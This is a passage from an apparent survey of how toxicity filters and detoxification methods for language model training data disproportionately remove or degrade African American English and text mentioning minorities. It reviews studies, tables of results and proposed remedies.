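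The results may not carry over to Reddit-linked text either. 4chan posts are short, hostile and easy to tell apart from ordinary web pages. Most toxic documents in OpenWebText are less clear-cut, so a model may not learn as distinct a concept of toxicity from them. The C4 text in the experiment was also not completely free of toxicity, so the experiment tested the effect of adding extreme text, not of filtering a Reddit-linked corpus. And the models had only a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

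Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who tried to teach their filtered models to refuse medical questions. Filtering whole documents made this harder, and the models had trouble telling which requests to refuse. That fits Li and colleagues' view that a model needs some knowledge of what it should avoid. But filtering individual tokens made refusal training work better than it did on an unfiltered model. Since toxic text has a less distinctive vocabulary than medicine, token filtering might not make later detoxification easier.

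## Side effects on minority dialects and on text about minorities

Most of the filters and detoxification methods above depend on a toxicity classifier, so a language model can inherit the classifier's bias against African American English and against text that names a minority. This happens in four steps:

1. People label a collection of comments or tweets. Some of them mistake ordinary words of a dialect for abuse. Separately, much of the real abuse in the collection names a minority, so the group's name appears mostly in toxic examples.
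2. A classifier trained on the labels learns to treat the dialect's words and the group's name as signs of toxicity.
3. A developer uses the classifier to discard training text or steer output, which removes harmless text along with the abuse.
4. The language model sees less of the dialect, or learns to avoid it, and gets worse at reading and writing it.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured dialect bias in two sets of labeled tweets and in a classifier trained on the first set. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a word-based detector. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first set (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35). The classifier called 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, against 9% of those in White-aligned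 English, the detector's category for English typical of white Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias with five Twitter datasets.

These correlations could partly reflect real differences in toxicity, since the first set was collected by searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech database. But Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. When they told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tweets were the same, so part of the original rating came from missing context.

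Annotators' beliefs also affect the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black text toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black text matched the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs better than other people's. A classifier can therefore score a group's speech as too toxic and abuse of that group as not toxic enough.

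### What C4's word list removed

A word list needs no labeled data, but it can have a similar effect. C4's list of obscenities was first drawn up for a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* sorted 100,000 of the pages dropped from C4 into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

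The blocklist used to filter C4 was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. Most of the sample was offensive or sexual, so the list removed much of what its users intended, but also a good deal of ordinary writing.

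The researchers then used the same dialect detector as Sap and colleagues to assign each page to its most likely variety of English.

| Variety | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

But the detector is unreliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check 1,054 C4 pages that the detector had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of pages where the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of pages where it gave 90% or more. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure therefore probably includes many pages about hip-hop that aren't in the dialect.

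A second tool, which detects grammar instead of vocabulary, supports the general finding. All 17 constructions it tracks, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action, were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the word list.

Deas and colleagues' detector classified only 2,684 of OpenWebText's 8 million documents (0.03%) as African American English, compared with 0.07% of C4. A model trained on OpenWebText therefore has little of the dialect to learn from, even before anyone filters for toxicity.

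### Whose writing a quality filter prefers

Quality filters can also favor some groups' writing. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) built the replica of GPT-3's partly Reddit-based filter that *AboutMe* reuses. They tested it on articles from American high school newspapers, and it tended to give higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

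*AboutMe* extends the test to 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One of its ten filters copies the Pile's Reddit-based filter. Keeping only the 10% of pages that this filter scores highest would retain 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers'. Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages and 26% of realtors'.

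Much of this is a preference for certain topics, and losing some real estate advertising may do a model little harm. But pages by people in less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower. The paper did not examine race or gender, but it found that CLD2, the language identifier used for the Pile, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and on others CLD2 misclassified English text that contained many foreign names.

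### Detoxifying GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of four detoxification methods on an already trained model, GPT-2 Medium. The first was further training on non-toxic text. The second, PPLM, adjusts the model's hidden states as it generates text. The third, GeDi, combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth generates ten outputs and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. All four methods used toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a set of online comments released by Jigsaw.

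The team measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and on 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so these factors correspond to increases in loss of

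ln 2.1 ≈ 0.74 and ln 4.3 ≈ 1.46

The damage to text that mentioned minorities was about twice as large on this scale.

Ordinary GPT-2 already had about three times as much perplexity on African American English as on White-aligned English. As the team strengthened the detoxification method GeDi, this ratio rose to almost 400. Few developers would use a model in that condition, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact ratio. The gap also widened with stronger detoxification for the other methods. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the team used one-hundredth of that strength in its main comparison.

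Human raters also found that all the methods reduced toxicity but hurt the quality of the writing more on prompts in African American English than on White-aligned ones. The researchers had the models add 30 tokens to the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, then asked three crowdworkers per pair to choose between a detoxified continuation and one from ordinary GPT-2. The biggest problem with the African American English prompts was staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations on that measure only half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones.

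Xu and colleagues trained the detoxification methods on online comments but tested them on tweets, and they accept that this mismatch probably explains part of the general loss of quality. The mismatch alone can't explain the gap between dialects, since both test sets consist of tweets. But tweets in African American English may differ more from online comments than White-aligned tweets do, in which case the mismatch would widen the gap. Training the detoxifiers on tweets in both dialects would have shown how much the mismatch contributes to the gap.

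Because of this loss, speakers of the dialect may have to switch to another kind of English to get good answers, and a model may refuse to discuss a group at all. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

### Filtering the training data and the output

Welbl and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4. They trained more copies after removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. They also tried PPLM and an output filter. The filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

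| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three methods | 0.01 | 0.08 |

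The training filters raised the model's loss on all groups of text, but not equally, and they can create weaknesses that the unfiltered model did not have. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering, the loss was higher for sentences about the women. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group (3.46, against 3.68 for European Americans), and filtering increased their loss the most.

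Filtering toxic text can also widen an existing gap in how well a model predicts different dialects. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, and filtering increased the difference. This agrees with the result from Xu and colleagues. The results on Wikipedia sentences add to the evidence that filtering does damage, because a mismatch between comments and tweets can't explain them.

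Human raters found the filtered models' output almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as ordinary output, with differences of at most 4%. But the prompts were web text from RealToxicityPrompts, so the test could easily miss problems with minority dialects.

### Why human raters reject high scores

Welbl and colleagues also collected at least three human ratings for each of about 300 continuations per model. The raters broadly confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but they increasingly disagreed with Perspective's high scores as detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, the raters found most of the continuations harmless that Perspective had rated as very likely toxic.

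When a model produces less toxic text, a larger share of the continuations a classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of the model's output is toxic, about 83% of the flagged continuations are toxic. If detoxification lowers the toxic share of output to 0.5%, only about 31% of them are.

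Many of the remaining errors involve minorities. Welbl and colleagues found that, for the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations with toxicity scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower the score at that point could remove harmless mentions of gay people with little or no reduction in abuse.

Loss can hide this kind of damage. Consider a filter that accepts each possible output with a probability of at least ε. It can reduce the relative probability of any text by no more than a factor of ε, so for a text of n tokens,

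increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If a filter rejected 95% of outputs that mentioned women, the loss on a 100-token text about women would rise by at most 0.03. The average loss would barely change, even though users would hardly ever see such text. In the team's own test, the output filter raised loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 across all groups, but that doesn't show that it treated the groups equally.

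### An audit of newer filters

These problems persist in newer tools. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's input and output for harmful content. The filters were C4's word list, a list of slurs, and two classifiers, one of them trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The researchers ran all seven tools on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a place of origin.

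The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The percentages are so high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They don't measure how often a filter flags an ordinary sentence about women or transgender people. The comparison also doesn't control for subject matter. If more of the sentences about transgender people came from pornographic sites, part of the difference would reflect that content rather than the mention of a group.

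Some results look like accidents of the sample. C4's list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4%, and a batch of similar pages could produce figures like these. Not every filter flagged text about minorities more often. The slur list flagged 3.5% of sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of sentences about cisgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of removing it against the harm of keeping it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students would probably have removed a larger share of typical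 flagged text. The exact percentages are unreliable with only two annotators, but such a large disagreement is still reason for concern about these systems.

The audit also suggests that the filters miss harmful text. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. Newer systems still behave partly like a word list. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each showed moderate agreement with C4's list (κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

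### The harm from unfiltered models

Leaving toxic text in the training data also harms minorities, because they are the main targets of toxic language and a model can reproduce it. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% of tweets in African American English and 59% of White-aligned tweets. The strictest training filter cut these figures to 22% and 14%.

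Those scores came from Perspective, whose bias against the dialect may explain the gap between the two groups. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect and found similar toxicity for both dialects. By their ratings, the filter reduced average toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned prompts. The 0.09 reduction for African American English has a standard error of about 0.05, so it is likely but not certain. Speakers of the dialect probably got less abuse from the filtered model, even though it was worse at predicting their language.

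Keeping every page in African American English wouldn't necessarily represent its speakers well either. Deas and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to generate and may reinforce stereotypes, but their three annotators hardly agreed on which texts.

Filters also miss prejudice expressed in polite language. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes a test of a question-answering model trained on C4, using 294,000 questions that required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which one was a bad driver. The model tended to favor "Jewish" and disfavor "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The paper did not show that the text caused the model's bias, but the difference remained after the word list was applied.

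There are still good reasons to filter toxic text, but a developer can't assume that lower toxicity only benefits the groups that receive the most abuse.

### Remedies

A good remedy has to reduce false alarms without missing more abuse. Raising the classifier's threshold can't do this, because it wrongly flags less text in a dialect but also misses more abuse of the dialect's speakers. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging text by its vocabulary instead of by what it does, and that researchers should measure them together. They tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the systems were worse than native speakers at telling harmful text from harmless text that looked similar. One system made the most errors of both kinds in the same language. Sabadin and colleagues expect a system that recognizes harmful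 behavior to work more evenly across languages, but they haven't tested one.

Better annotation would address the problem at its source. Telling annotators about dialect helped in Sap and colleagues' experiment, although some annotators may only have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such hints can also reinforce annotators' biases. Developers could hire native speakers instead, but the low agreement among Deas and colleagues' annotators suggests that native speakers wouldn't settle every case either.

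Others have tried to correct the classifier. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a way to train one so that it can't easily use signs of dialect. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, call the resulting gains small and compare several other methods. Their ordinary classifier flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in African American English as toxic. Training it to rely less on dialect lowered this only to 16.1%, while training it on the hardest-to-learn third of the data lowered it to 13.7%.

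Changing the labels worked best. Zhou and colleagues took tweets in African American English that annotators had labeled toxic and had GPT-3 rewrite them in White-aligned English. If a classifier found the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in the dialect.

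The classifier trained on the relabeled data still flagged Black authors' tweets more often than white authors' (10.6% against 6.9%, down from 12.6% and 7.2%). Its F1 score fell only from 92.3 to 91.6, which suggests it still caught most abuse, but the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in practice, partly because it relies on GPT-3, which had probably seen little African American English.

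Token filters discard less text, but a token classifier trained on biased labels would still flag the dialect's words. With loss masking, which keeps those words as context, the model might learn to read the dialect but not write it. Rathi and Radford tested their token filter on medical text, and the IF-Guide experiments did not measure effects on dialects.

No remedy appears to have reduced both harms in a language model. Zhou and colleagues made a classifier fairer but did not use it to filter or detoxify a language model. Welbl and colleagues' filter made a model less abusive toward speakers of African American English but worse at their dialect. Nobody seems to have tried preference training in which both texts in each pair are in the same dialect. This might do better, because dialect would not separate the preferred text from the rejected one.
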